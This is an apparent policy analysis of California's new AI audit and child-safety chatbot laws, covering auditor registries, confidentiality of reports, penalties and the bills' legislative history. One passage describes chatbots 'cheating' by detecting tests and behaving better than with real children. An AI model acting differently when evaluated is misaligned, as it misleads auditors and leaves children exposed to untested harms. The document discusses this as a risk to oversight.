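No company has to use an IVO. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires any company to undergo an audit. SB 813 expressly disclaims such a requirement, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. Only Adam's Law requires companies to have a child safety audit.

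An IVO that conducts a child safety audit in 2030 must also be on the AB 1405 registry. Designation should be more informative than registration to an operator choosing between auditors, because GovOps will have judged the IVO's expertise and not merely listed it. An operator could also hire an IVO in 2028 to partly address the timing gap, if GovOps has designated any by then. SB 813 sets a deadline for the criteria but none for the first designation.

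Earlier versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious than the final law. In 2025 the bill would have given developers a presumption against liability for harm if a state-approved private body had certified their AI system. By July 2026 the bill had dropped that presumption and instead proposed a state commission that would write two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and one for companies that go well beyond it. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes IVOs under that plan as "super-auditors". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law replaces the commission with working groups, convened by GovOps, that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

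An audit now gives a company a modest benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard that GovOps identified is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

### Who could do the work

Accounting firms have the most experience with internal controls, which are the main subject of a child safety audit. They know how to sample records, test whether staff followed a procedure, and document what they found. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act much as financial accounting firms do. Accounting methods are well suited to checking a release log, but an accounting firm would need outside help to assess a conversation in which a 14-year-old hints at self-harm.

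Specialist AI audit firms know more about testing AI systems. The Assembly privacy committee's 2025 analysis of AB 1405, on the CalMatters page, names Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI, and says the field exists largely because of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. Experience with those audits is only partly relevant to child safety, because they mostly compare how software treats groups of applicants. According to *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025), BABL AI has audited AI systems since 2018 and also sells consulting. It could not audit controls it had helped a client design.

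Nonprofits and researchers have done much of the public testing of chatbots with simulated children. AB 1405 defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, which should include an incorporated nonprofit. SB 813's definition expressly includes nonprofits and academic institutions. A campaign group that has publicly called for a ban on a product may have trouble meeting the duty of impartial judgment when auditing it. Many testing groups also have little experience reviewing a company's records.

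Few organizations have all the skills, so a mixed team is the most likely arrangement. An accounting or AI audit firm might register and lead the work, a testing group might run the simulated conversations, and an adolescent psychologist might judge the results. AB 1405's competence rule suits this arrangement because it applies to the team as a whole. It is less clear whether the testing group would need its own registration. The ban covers anyone who "conducts" a covered audit, so a subcontractor with a large role would be wise to register.

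Whether there are enough auditors depends on the year. The first round may need only a handful of capable teams, because few companies have both products open to children and revenue above $500 million. Some of those teams will also be sought for audits in Illinois. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of major AI developers. With so few clients, a specialist firm could come to depend on one or two of them, which would threaten its independence even if it held no shares in them and employed none of their former staff.

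Demand for audits will jump when the revenue threshold ends on January 1, 2032. Dozens of small companion apps could then need their first audit by the same day. Their operators will want cheap audits, and firms will be tempted to provide them by checking only a few documents. The competence rule is supposed to prevent this, but GovOps would first have to learn of such an audit, most likely from a complaint, which the app's operator has no reason to make.

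### The dispute over registration

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, led the opposition to AB 1405. Its 2025 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, argues that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources to do the work. It adds that there was no guarantee that the field would be ready by 2027, when the bill was then due to apply.

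The objection about standards is the hardest to answer. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be none. Two competent auditors could examine the same operator in 2028 using different methods and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule. The lack of a conduct framework is a weaker reason to oppose this bill, because AB 1405 creates one. The two-year delay also gives the field more time.

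BSA also warned that state-specific standards would undermine international ones. An ISO/IEC committee had already published more than 20 AI-related standards. The warning now looks exaggerated, since AB 1405 sets no technical standards and refers auditors to existing ones, including ISO's. GovOps could still add professional rules that differ from those elsewhere. BSA repeated its concern about fragmentation when the governor signed the bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI, which BSA's 2025 letter lists as a member, supported both AB 1405 and SB 813, and Anthropic supported AB 1405.

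Instead of audits, BSA prefers impact assessments, in which a company studies the risks of its own product. Adam's Law already requires a similar risk assessment, but without an audit, nobody outside the company would check whether it was done honestly.

A second group of opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the field "virtually non-existent" and warned that poor audits could damage trust in auditing itself. They wanted auditors to have certified credentials, a duty of confidentiality, and legal consequences for misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection inferred from this that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. AB 1405 meets some of these demands, but it requires no certification and, in its final form, imposes no general duty of confidentiality. The opponents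 have a point about credentials that supporters of strict audits might share, because a registry without an entry test can make a weak auditor look official.

Supporters mostly replied that the field will grow once there is work for it. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that new markets lead people to "pivot to fill the void" and that a public list would help companies find auditors. New York's hiring law is some evidence that the field would grow, since audit firms appeared after it passed. The Assembly privacy committee's 2025 analysis cited a 2024 KPMG survey in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. KPMG sells audits, so that figure deserves little weight. The committee argued more convincingly that even an imperfect outside audit is more independent than a developer's review of itself.

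The registry's cost could affect the supply of auditors too. GovOps estimated that it would need $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. According to an Assembly analysis, that sum is the initial cost, and fees would cover some or all of the later expense. AB 1405 caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the registry but does not require them to cover it. If 50 auditors had to cover $5 million a year, each would owe $100,000, enough to keep out many nonprofits and small firms. With 500 auditors, each would owe $10,000. The state will probably have to subsidize the registry in its first years if it wants small auditors to join.

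## Where the findings go and how the duties are enforced

The auditor gives the full report of a child safety audit to the operator, and nobody else receives it automatically. The operator then writes two summaries, a more detailed one for the attorney general and a high-level one for the public.

Suppose the auditor of Marlow, the invented chatbot from the earlier examples, delivers the report on November 15, 2030. The auditor found that the operator usually follows its crisis protocol but left a child without help in three of 60 flagged conversations. The auditor also found that an engineer's untested deletion had made Marlow worse at detecting scattered hints of suicide.

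### The two summaries

Under the final text on GovBuddy, the operator has 30 business days to send its summary to the attorney general, which gives Marlow's operator until about the end of December. The operator must describe the auditor's findings on all five parts of the report, so it cannot leave out a material deviation. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, but "not under penalty of perjury". A false summary would probably still break Adam's Law, because it does not describe the auditor's findings, and a prosecutor could seek a civil penalty.

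A vague summary is a more likely problem than a false one. Marlow's operator could write that the auditor found "isolated exceptions" in its crisis response, which is arguably accurate, but the attorney general would not learn that the company had failed about one child in 20. Neither Adam's Law nor AB 1405 requires the auditor to approve the summary, and a confidentiality clause in the audit contract could stop the auditor from publicly correcting it.

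The operator's summary may also leave out the suggested remedies and the audit's limitations, which a registered auditor's full report must include, according to the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters. For example, if the operator refused to let the auditor interview the manager responsible for the crisis protocol, the summary would not have to mention this.

The operator must post the public summary within 90 days of receiving the report, so Marlow's is due by February 13, 2031. The statute requires only a "high-level summary" of the results, with no minimum contents and no attestation, so a few uninformative paragraphs might be enough.

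### Access to the full report

The attorney general may obtain the full report only "for cause", a phrase the law does not define. A run of complaints, a lawsuit over a child's death, or a summary that discloses a serious deviation would presumably be enough. But the best evidence of a problem may be in the report itself. If Marlow's operator writes a bland summary and nobody complains, the attorney general may have no cause to ask for more.

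Once the attorney general asks, the operator has another 30 business days to hand over the report. It may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, but it must say that it has withheld something and why. The law has no procedure for disputes over redactions, so the attorney general might have to go to court. Adam's Law does not appear to remove the attorney general's general powers to subpoena documents in an investigation.

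The report is confidential once the attorney general has it, but the attorney general may use it to enforce the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes earlier versions of the bill that expressly allowed the attorney general to share reports with other public prosecutors for enforcement. The final text does not include that permission. A district attorney can sue Marlow's operator but has no stated right to read the audit first.

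The confidentiality clause covers "a child safety audit report submitted to the Attorney General" and does not mention the summary. Under the California Public Records Act, anyone may request a state agency's records unless an exemption applies. A journalist could ask for the summary that Marlow's operator sent to the attorney general. The operator would reply that a summary of a confidential report must also be confidential, and no court has decided the point.

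| Document | Public | Attorney general | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-level audit summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary for the attorney general | Perhaps, through a records request | Yes | Same as the public |
| Full audit report | No | For cause, with redactions | No |
| Risk assessment | No | Only through an investigation or lawsuit | No |

Researchers have no special access, although earlier versions of the bill would have given them some.

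### Incident reports

Complaints from outside the company are a second source of information and could give the attorney general the cause she or he needs. From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must have a public channel for third parties to report incidents involving a risk to a child. A teacher who sees a disturbing conversation on a student's phone could use it. By January 1, 2028, the attorney general must open a separate channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots, including complaints that do not involve children.

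The law does not require the operator to answer a report within a set time or publish the reports it receives. An earlier version would have let people see high-level summaries of other reports made to the same operator, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026). Without those summaries, a parent who reports a problem cannot find out whether 50 other parents have reported it too.

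Starting on July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their safeguards and on how often they referred users to crisis services. The office must post data from these reports on its website. A company with millions of teenage users that reported almost no referrals would invite questions, though the figures cannot show how many children its chatbot failed to refer.

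Complaints matter most for operators below the revenue threshold, which need no audit until 2032. But complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because parents may never see their child's conversations, and a teenager who has grown dependent on a chatbot is unlikely to report it.

### Penalties

Public prosecutors, including the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers, can sue over any violation of Adam's Law, such as a late audit, a skipped risk assessment or a missing summary. A court may impose up to $5,000 "per affected child" for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The money goes to the office that brought the case, or to a special enforcement fund if the attorney general brought it. Among public prosecutors, only the attorney general may seek an injunction, such as an order to have an overdue audit performed.

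The statute does not define "negligent" or "intentional". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for definitions, but the Assembly Committee on Judiciary considered them unnecessary because both terms are common in tort law. A violation by Marlow's operator would probably be negligent if it forgot the audit deadline, but intentional if it chose to skip the audit because of its price. An operator that reasonably but wrongly believed an earlier audit of a comparable chatbot was sufficient might owe no penalty, though the attorney general could still ask a court to order a new audit.

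In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and four other trade groups called an early version of the bill "excessively punitive". They objected that prosecutors could recover penalties and punitive damages without proving harm, and that each missed notice to a child would count as a separate violation. The legislature later removed the punitive damages and the clause on missed notices. Prosecutors still do not have to prove that a child suffered harm, which makes sense because the duties are meant to prevent harm.

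### What a missed audit could cost

Suppose Marlow's operator deliberately skips the audit due in November 2030 and is not audited until November 2032. During those two years, 100,000 Californian children use Marlow. The company's system flags 1,200 conversations as imminent threats, each with a different child, and the company mishandles 60 of them. Two of the children in those 60 conversations suffer serious injuries that a proper response would have prevented.

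The maximum penalty depends on which of these children the missed audit "affected", and the law leaves that term undefined.

| Who counts as an affected child | Number | Maximum if negligent | Maximum if intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every child who used Marlow | 100,000 | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Children whose crisis the company mishandled | 60 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Children with serious injuries | 2 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
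| Nobody, because an audit does not directly affect a child | 0 | $0 | $0 |

If only the 60 children count, the maximum penalty is $900,000, so skipping the audit could cost less than a thorough one, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more. If every child user counts, the maximum is $1.5 billion, three quarters of the operator's $2 billion annual revenue.

The wording of the penalties section favors a broad reading of "affected child". A child who sues must have suffered "an actual harm", whereas the clause on public prosecutors refers only to an "affected child". The legislature presumably used different words because it meant a larger group. Reading the clause so that a missed audit affects no child would also leave the audit duty without any civil penalty.

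Deciding whether to count 60 children or 100,000 is harder. A prosecutor would argue that an audit protects everyone who uses the chatbot, so all of them went without that protection. The operator would answer that most of them had ordinary conversations that an audit would not have changed. Even a court that agreed with the prosecutor would be unlikely to impose $1.5 billion, since the amounts are maximums and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. A prosecutor would probably start with a demand based on the larger number and settle for a small fraction of it.

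A missed audit probably counts as one violation, however long the delay, because the law has no daily penalty. An operator that skips the audit also does not commit further violations by failing to produce the summaries, because both summary deadlines run from the day it receives a report.

### Why families cannot sue over a missing audit

Families can sue under Adam's Law only over the duties in section 21812(d)(1) to (5). These cover the crisis protocol, the safeguards and usage reminders, the default settings and parental controls, the notices that the chatbot is an AI, and the reasonable measures against 14 kinds of harmful behavior. The risk assessment is in section 21812(a) and the audit is in section 21814, so families cannot sue over either. The legislative digest printed above the statute still describes a right to sue over any violation of the chapter, but the statute itself is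 narrower.

The same limit excludes some violations that affect children more directly. If Marlow's operator sold a child's personal information, the family could not sue under Adam's Law, because the data rules are in section 21813. California's Unfair Competition Law often lets people who have lost money sue over breaches of other statutes, but Adam's Law expressly bars private plaintiffs from using it this way.

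Even where families can sue, the child must have suffered actual harm because of the violation. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". The Assembly Committee on Judiciary gives the example of a chatbot that discourages a child from telling a professional or another suitable adult about a health concern, and the child then has a mental health episode. A family that wins its case can recover its actual damages and legal costs. It can also ask for an injunction, which a district attorney cannot do.

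Proving that the violation caused the harm will often be the hardest part. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective asked California to copy a provision from a New York bill. If a chatbot encouraged harmful conduct and a child was then harmed by it, a court would presume that the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The committee worried that this might appear to favor one side, and the final law does not include the presumption.

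There is a reasonable argument for letting only prosecutors enforce the audit duty. A missing audit rarely injures anyone by itself, and a family suing over one would have to show that an auditor would have found the problem and that the company would have fixed it in time. But this limit means that nobody else can enforce the duty if prosecutors are busy or uninterested.

Families can still sue under other laws. They can bring negligence and product liability claims like those in the Raine case, and SB 243 gives anyone injured by a breach of its remaining rules the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet complained that this left operators facing three overlapping kinds of lawsuit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). A family could also cite a missing risk assessment as evidence that the company's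 safety measures were unreasonable.

### After a bad audit

Adam's Law does not expressly require Marlow's operator to fix what the auditor found or take Marlow off the market. The 42 attorneys general asked for more in their December 2025 letter, including well-documented recall procedures for companies that could not stop dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs.

The operator would still be unwise to do nothing. It has a continuing duty to take reasonable measures against encouragement of self-harm, and after November 15 it knows that deleting a sentence made Marlow worse at detecting when teenagers are in danger. If it doesn't restore the sentence, a prosecutor can argue that any resulting violation is intentional, which would triple the maximum penalty. The attorney general could also ask a court to order changes.

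Marlow's next substantial modification will add to the pressure to fix the problem, because it will require a new risk assessment, and one that ignored a problem the auditor had just documented could hardly count as "comprehensive". Marlow had five such modifications in the previous two years, so it will probably need a new assessment within months. A chatbot that rarely changes could go much longer without a fix.

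The report could also help a family in court. Suppose one of the three children the operator left without help later attempted suicide. The family could sue over the crisis protocol and ask the operator for the audit report as evidence. The confidentiality clause protects reports that the attorney general holds, but the law does not expressly protect the operator's own copy from a plaintiff's request. A judge might order the operator to produce the report and forbid the family to publish it.

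### Confidentiality and publication

The main arguments for keeping the findings confidential are that it encourages candor and protects trade secrets. CalChamber wrote that companies usually keep their internal risk analyses confidential, and that publishing them would discourage honest assessments because the analyses could become "fodder for litigation". It also opposed letting the attorney general share audit reports with academic researchers and advocacy organizations. TechNet objected even to filing confidentially with the attorney general. The legislature accepted part of this argument, justifying the confidentiality clause as needed to protect companies' proprietary information.

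The candor argument is stronger for risk assessments than for audits, because a company has less control over a report an outsider writes. Staff may still put less in writing if they expect an auditor's report to become public, but they already have that worry under present law, because a plaintiff may be able to obtain the report.

Trade secrets and privacy justify redacting parts of the findings, but not keeping all of them secret. An operator should be able to withhold the design of its safety filter, the names of children and the exact wording that gets past its safeguards, but the number of times it failed to help a child in danger is not a trade secret in any ordinary sense.

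Publication would help parents compare chatbots and let researchers see whether the same failure occurs at several companies. It would also expose weak auditors. If Marlow's auditor had checked only a few documents, another auditor could notice this in a published report. Under Adam's Law, perhaps only the operator will ever read the report. The 42 attorneys general asked companies to let independent researchers test their systems before release and publish the findings without company approval. Readers would then not have to rely on the company's own summary.

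Publishing every report in full would probably make operators fight harder over what auditors may see. A better-defined public summary would avoid most of that conflict. The law could require every operator to list its material deviations, the size of the samples behind them and anything the auditor could not examine. Marlow's operator would then have to tell parents that it had left a child without help in three of the 60 conversations the auditor checked.

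## How yearly audits became audits every two years

SB 1119 required yearly audits and risk assessments in every version that legislative committees analyzed between April and July 2026. Legislators dropped both yearly requirements in amendments on August 17 and 28, the second three days before the bill passed. Committee staff explained most of the spring changes in writing, and several were plainly concessions to industry. The August changes mattered more, but the reasons for them are harder to establish.

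### AB 1064 and the ballot proposals

In 2025 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a ban instead of audits. Her bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit conversation. The Senate had already narrowed the bill by removing several provisions that "raised opposition concerns", according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) lists whistleblower protections and a limit on training AI with children's information among the removed provisions.

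Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, which the Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted, he warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of chatbots. His worry was reasonable, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never give a bad answer, and a cautious company would probably have barred minors. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026. Risk assessments and audits suited such a bill because they let a company keep serving children while reducing risks it cannot eliminate.

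Legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 243 in 2025. The requirement was still in the July 3 version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Appropriations described in *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet later wrote that the legislature removed it after companies explained the compliance burden and the risk to proprietary information. TechNet is a trade group with an interest in claiming credit for the removal, but the dates are consistent with its account.

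Meanwhile, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, prepared rival ballot measures on children and AI. Early in 2026 they combined the two into a single measure that would have covered both risk assessments and audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI had therefore accepted outside audits in principle before legislators debated SB 1119.

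On March 18, child safety and civil society groups attacked the measure in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now objected that the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. CalChamber also preferred to leave the issue to the legislature, where every interested group could take part. By April 21 the two sponsors had paused their campaign, but the Assembly privacy committee noted that their ballot committee remained open, so they could presumably have revived the measure if the bills had stalled. By July 1 they had halted it.

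### The March and April versions

Senator Padilla carried SB 1119, while Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried a matching bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. The Senate Judiciary Committee traced both bills to meetings with interested groups after the veto, and the Assembly privacy committee described the bills as building on the ballot measure. Both accounts are probably right, since the bills covered the same main subjects as the measure.

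The March 25 text, which the Senate privacy committee analyzed for its April 20 hearing, required the attorney general to write the audit rules by January 1, 2028. According to a California Legislature analysis, those rules would have covered auditors' eligibility, ethics and procedures, and the contents of their reports. Each operator would then have had 180 days to undergo a first audit, with another every year. If the attorney general had finished the rules on January 1, 2028, first audits would have been due by June 29, 2028, about six months earlier than under the final law. Any delay in the rules would also have delayed the audits.

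The attorney general would have received all full reports and could have shared them in confidence with prosecutors, researchers and child safety organizations. Each year, the attorney general would also have published a summary of every audit and reported on common deficiencies, compliance rates and new risks across the industry.

The yearly risk assessment had to address five subjects: the likelihood of covered harm, differences in risk by age and stage of development, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use, and relevant research and official guidance. CalChamber criticized this list in an April 14 letter co-signed by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and three other trade groups. CalChamber asked how an operator could supply data from actual use before releasing a new chatbot. That is a fair question about a new product, but an operator updating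 an existing one would have plenty of data. CalChamber also objected that estimating the likelihood of harm meant estimating how likely the company was to break the law. This objection is less convincing, because a chatbot can harm a child even if its operator has taken every reasonable measure.

Legislators amended SB 1119 on April 28 after hearings in two Senate committees. Most of the changes were "responsive to the industry coalition's concerns", in the words of the Assembly privacy committee's staff, who were describing the same package for AB 2023. Two of them bear directly on audits and assessments, and both are well-documented concessions:

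- The attorney general could no longer share audit reports with child safety organizations. The Senate privacy committee quoted the industry coalition's warning that sharing "creates serious risks for businesses" and then suggested removing the provision.
- Privacy intrusions and discrimination counted as covered harms only if they involved rights or conduct covered by state or federal law. CalChamber had proposed the phrase "privacy rights protected by state or federal law", and legislators put those exact words into the bill.

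One April change made the bill stricter. The March version required operators to reduce only the risks that their own assessments had identified. Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, wanted the duty to cover any risk to children. Legislators agreed but reversed the change in August.

The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 on May 19, and the Assembly passed AB 2023 by 66 to 8. In June legislators exempted colleges and employers from both bills but kept the yearly audits and assessments. They later put the final agreement into SB 1119 alone. On August 30 the Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file at Padilla's request, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026).

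### What supporters wanted

The lawmakers put fairly little emphasis on audits in their public case. Their statement on AB 2023 mentions third-party audits and state auditing standards in a long list of safeguards. Padilla relied more on a comparison with social media, arguing in a press release from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) that "the stakes are too high to make the same mistakes again".

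Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, called risk assessments, third-party audits and incident reporting essential parts of the bill, according to the Assembly privacy committee. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Los Angeles Unified School District welcomed outside oversight to make sure that the protections were "enforced and working as intended". Mothers Against Media Addiction argued that chatbots should meet basic safety standards, as cribs and car seats do. That argument supports regulating chatbots in general, and it would support a product test at least as well as an audit of a company's internal controls.

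The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego School of Law opposed the bill in April because it considered the protections too weak. It wanted a ban on chatbots that manipulate children into returning repeatedly, and it objected that psychological harm counted only if it was severe. It also wanted risk assessments to address what it called AI "cheating", in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with a real child. The institute called this the greatest threat to risk assessment, according to a Senate floor analysis.

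The concern about cheating applies to both duties. If a chatbot can tell a simulated teenager from a real one, the operator's tests will understate the danger, and an auditor who reads only the test records will repeat the mistake. The final law does not mention this problem. An operator could partly address it by comparing its tests with a sample of real conversations. That would have fitted well with the April requirement to consider data from actual use.

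By June 16 the institute had changed its position to "support if amended", according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, though it still wanted New York's proposed presumption that the chatbot had caused a child's injury. The final law met some of the institute's requests on manipulation, such as the duty on simulated romantic interest, but still covers only severe psychological harm.

Two other groups wanted changes to the audits themselves. Fathom, an AI policy organization, preferred requirements tailored to each system's risks and proposed the independent verification organizations in SB 813. Oakland Privacy asked for audits every two years instead of every year, though it also wanted to broaden the bill to protect adults.

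### What opponents wanted

CalChamber argued that audits need clear standards and cannot settle how a platform affects children. It pointed out that researchers who had spent their careers studying the effects of technology had not reached clear conclusions, and doubted that an auditing firm could do better. This objection would be strong if auditors had to measure whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, but it is much weaker against a compliance audit. An auditor does not need to know how chatbots affect teenagers to find out whether a company skipped a risk assessment or ignored its crisis protocol.

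The coalition also cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms. It claimed that companies there had spent millions of dollars on fees and that each audit began as soon as the last one ended. American Innovators Network repeated the complaint and added that startups might not be able to find an auditor. It told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that a large platform "can buy its way into that market".

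TechNet opposed the audits too, but it spoke well of risk assessments when it argued against fixed limits on children's daily use, preferring to let each operator tailor its protections to the risks it had found. Those two positions are hard to reconcile, because if a company uses its own assessment to set how long a 14-year-old can talk to its chatbot, there is more reason for an outsider to check that assessment.

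The California Society of Certified Public Accountants wanted accountants to be exempt from any new audit regulations, since they already follow professional rules for this kind of work. It did not object to high standards for everyone else, and asked that auditors be independent, competent and answerable to a body that could discipline them.

### What changed in August

The June 25 version of SB 1119, which the Assembly privacy committee considered on July 1, still included the yearly duties. The final law differs from the April version on almost every important point about audits and assessments.

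| Subject | April 28 version | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of risk assessments | Every year | Before each release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Contents of an assessment | Likelihood of harm, age differences, known vulnerabilities, data from use, research and guidance | Results and methods of evaluations, benchmarks and research consulted, outside experts consulted |
| Risks the operator must reduce | Any child safety risk | Those identified in the assessment |
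| Timing of audits | Every year, starting within 180 days of the attorney general's rules | Every two years, starting by January 1, 2029, or before a later launch |
| Auditors | Certified by the attorney general | On the state registry from 2029 |
| What the attorney general gets | Every full report | The operator's summary, and the full report only for cause |
| What the public gets | The attorney general's yearly report, with a summary of each audit | The operator's own high-level summary |
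| What researchers get | Audit reports in confidence, and anonymized data | No special access |
| Revenue threshold for audits | None | $500 million until 2032 |

These changes reduce the number of audits. Suppose an operator always waits until the last permitted day. Under the April version, it would have undergone five audits by the end of 2032, assuming the attorney general finished the rules on time. Under the final law, it needs two in the same period if it is above the revenue threshold, unless a riskier update requires an extra one. If it stays below the threshold, it needs only one.

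The final law is firmer than the earlier versions in a few ways. The deadline for the first audit does not depend on the attorney general finishing regulations, and the statute itself specifies what the audit report must contain. The law also requires an extra audit before a riskier update, which does not appear in the committees' accounts of the earlier versions. For a chatbot that changes often, this extra audit could matter more than a regular yearly one.

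Legislators discussed the August text only briefly in public. CalMatters lists no committee hearing on SB 1119 after July 1 and records seven minutes of discussion on the Assembly floor and six on the Senate floor, all on August 31. According to LegiScan, an Assembly committee approved the bill 11 to 1 on August 13, but that was four days before the first August amendment.

The late rewrite probably explains the errors in GovBuddy's opening summary. The summary also refers to considering the likelihood of harm and to a role for the attorney general starting in 2028, both of which come from the earlier versions. A reader who relied on the committee analyses from April to July would make the same mistakes.

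### Which August changes were concessions

"We negotiated for months with stakeholders to get this right," Wicks said after the final vote, in a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Her statement confirms that they bargained, but not who obtained what. For most of the August changes, the best evidence of who obtained them is a match between a group's requests and the final law.

The change to the rules for auditors is the most clearly documented. On July 1, the Assembly privacy committee described the accountants' objections and then suggested that Padilla align the bill's auditing rules with SB 813 and AB 1405. The final law relies on AB 1405's registry, which lets accountants follow their own profession's rules. This was at least partly a concession to accountants, but it also meant the state did not have to run two separate systems for approving auditors.

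The evidence is too ambiguous to call the move to audits every two years a victory for industry. The change answers CalChamber's complaint about endless auditing, but Oakland Privacy had also been requesting it since April. There is also a practical case for it, because a thorough audit can take months and a yearly cycle would leave a company little time to fix the problems before the next audit.

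The new timing of risk assessments is not clearly a win for industry either. CalChamber had called yearly assessments too prescriptive, and the final law drops the list of factors it disliked. But companies that often make substantial changes to their chatbots now need more assessments.

Legislators may have reduced the attorney general's role and cut the public report to satisfy companies, save money, or both. CalChamber wanted the legislature, not the attorney general, to decide what audits should involve, as the final law does. According to the Senate floor analysis, the Senate Appropriations Committee had warned of "significant" one-time costs for writing the regulations and "major" yearly costs for the public report. The committee that voted on August 13 was presumably Assembly Appropriations, which Wicks chairs and which examines what bills would cost the state.

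Giving the attorney general a summary instead of the full report seems to have been a concession to TechNet, which had objected to giving the office the full report. No document confirms this, but cost is a poor explanation because receiving a confidential file costs the state very little.

The same inference is stronger for researchers' access to the reports. CalChamber had asked in April that nobody outside government receive them. Legislators removed child safety organizations' access that month and researchers' access in August, so the coalition got everything it had asked for. Its concern had some basis in the drafting. The April version defined a "qualified researcher" as someone who met any one of three conditions. One condition required only a commitment to ethical research and the ability to protect confidential data, so an advocacy group could probably have qualified despite the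 amendment meant to exclude it. Legislators could have fixed this by requiring all three conditions. Instead they removed researchers' access entirely, even to anonymized data, which posed much less risk to trade secrets.

The $500 million threshold matches the American Innovators Network's objection about the cost to startups. The largest companies benefit from other changes, especially less frequent audits and more limited disclosure.

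OpenAI backed the final bill, which Forlini's article presents as a shift in the company's strategy. The shift on audits was smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had already sponsored a ballot measure that included them. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's support depended on the August changes or whether it would have accepted a stricter version.

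## Audit duties in other AI laws

The audit most similar to California's child safety audit is in Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. It covers catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to build, and has no rules on companion chatbots, but the two audits share a revenue threshold and much of their wording.

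Most other recent AI laws let companies check themselves. Outside audits have already taken place under New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's Digital Services Act, but the audit duties in Illinois and California have not begun.

### Which companies Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". It defines this as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs use, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

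Adam's Law covers companies that offer chatbots to users, while the Illinois law covers companies that train frontier models. A company that earned $600 million a year from a teenage companion app built on a rented model would need a child safety audit but not an Illinois one. Anthropic would need only the Illinois audit, because it trains frontier models but bars users under 18. OpenAI and Google will probably need both. It is less clear whether a company that retrains somebody else's model would need an Illinois audit, since the Illinois definition counts fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute.

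The Illinois threshold avoids two problems with California's. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a small subsidiary of a large company clearly qualifies, and it gives a newly qualifying developer 90 days before the audit duty begins. If a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2029, the duty applies from April 1, 2030. Under California's law, a chatbot operator in the same position would have its first child safety audit due on January 1, 2030, with no grace period. The Illinois threshold also has no end date, while California's ends in 2032.

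From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the state's law. The agency publishes a list of the developers that have filed, which helps the public see which ones will need an audit. California has no such list of chatbot operators, so a prosecutor would first have to work out which companies allow child users and earn enough to be covered.

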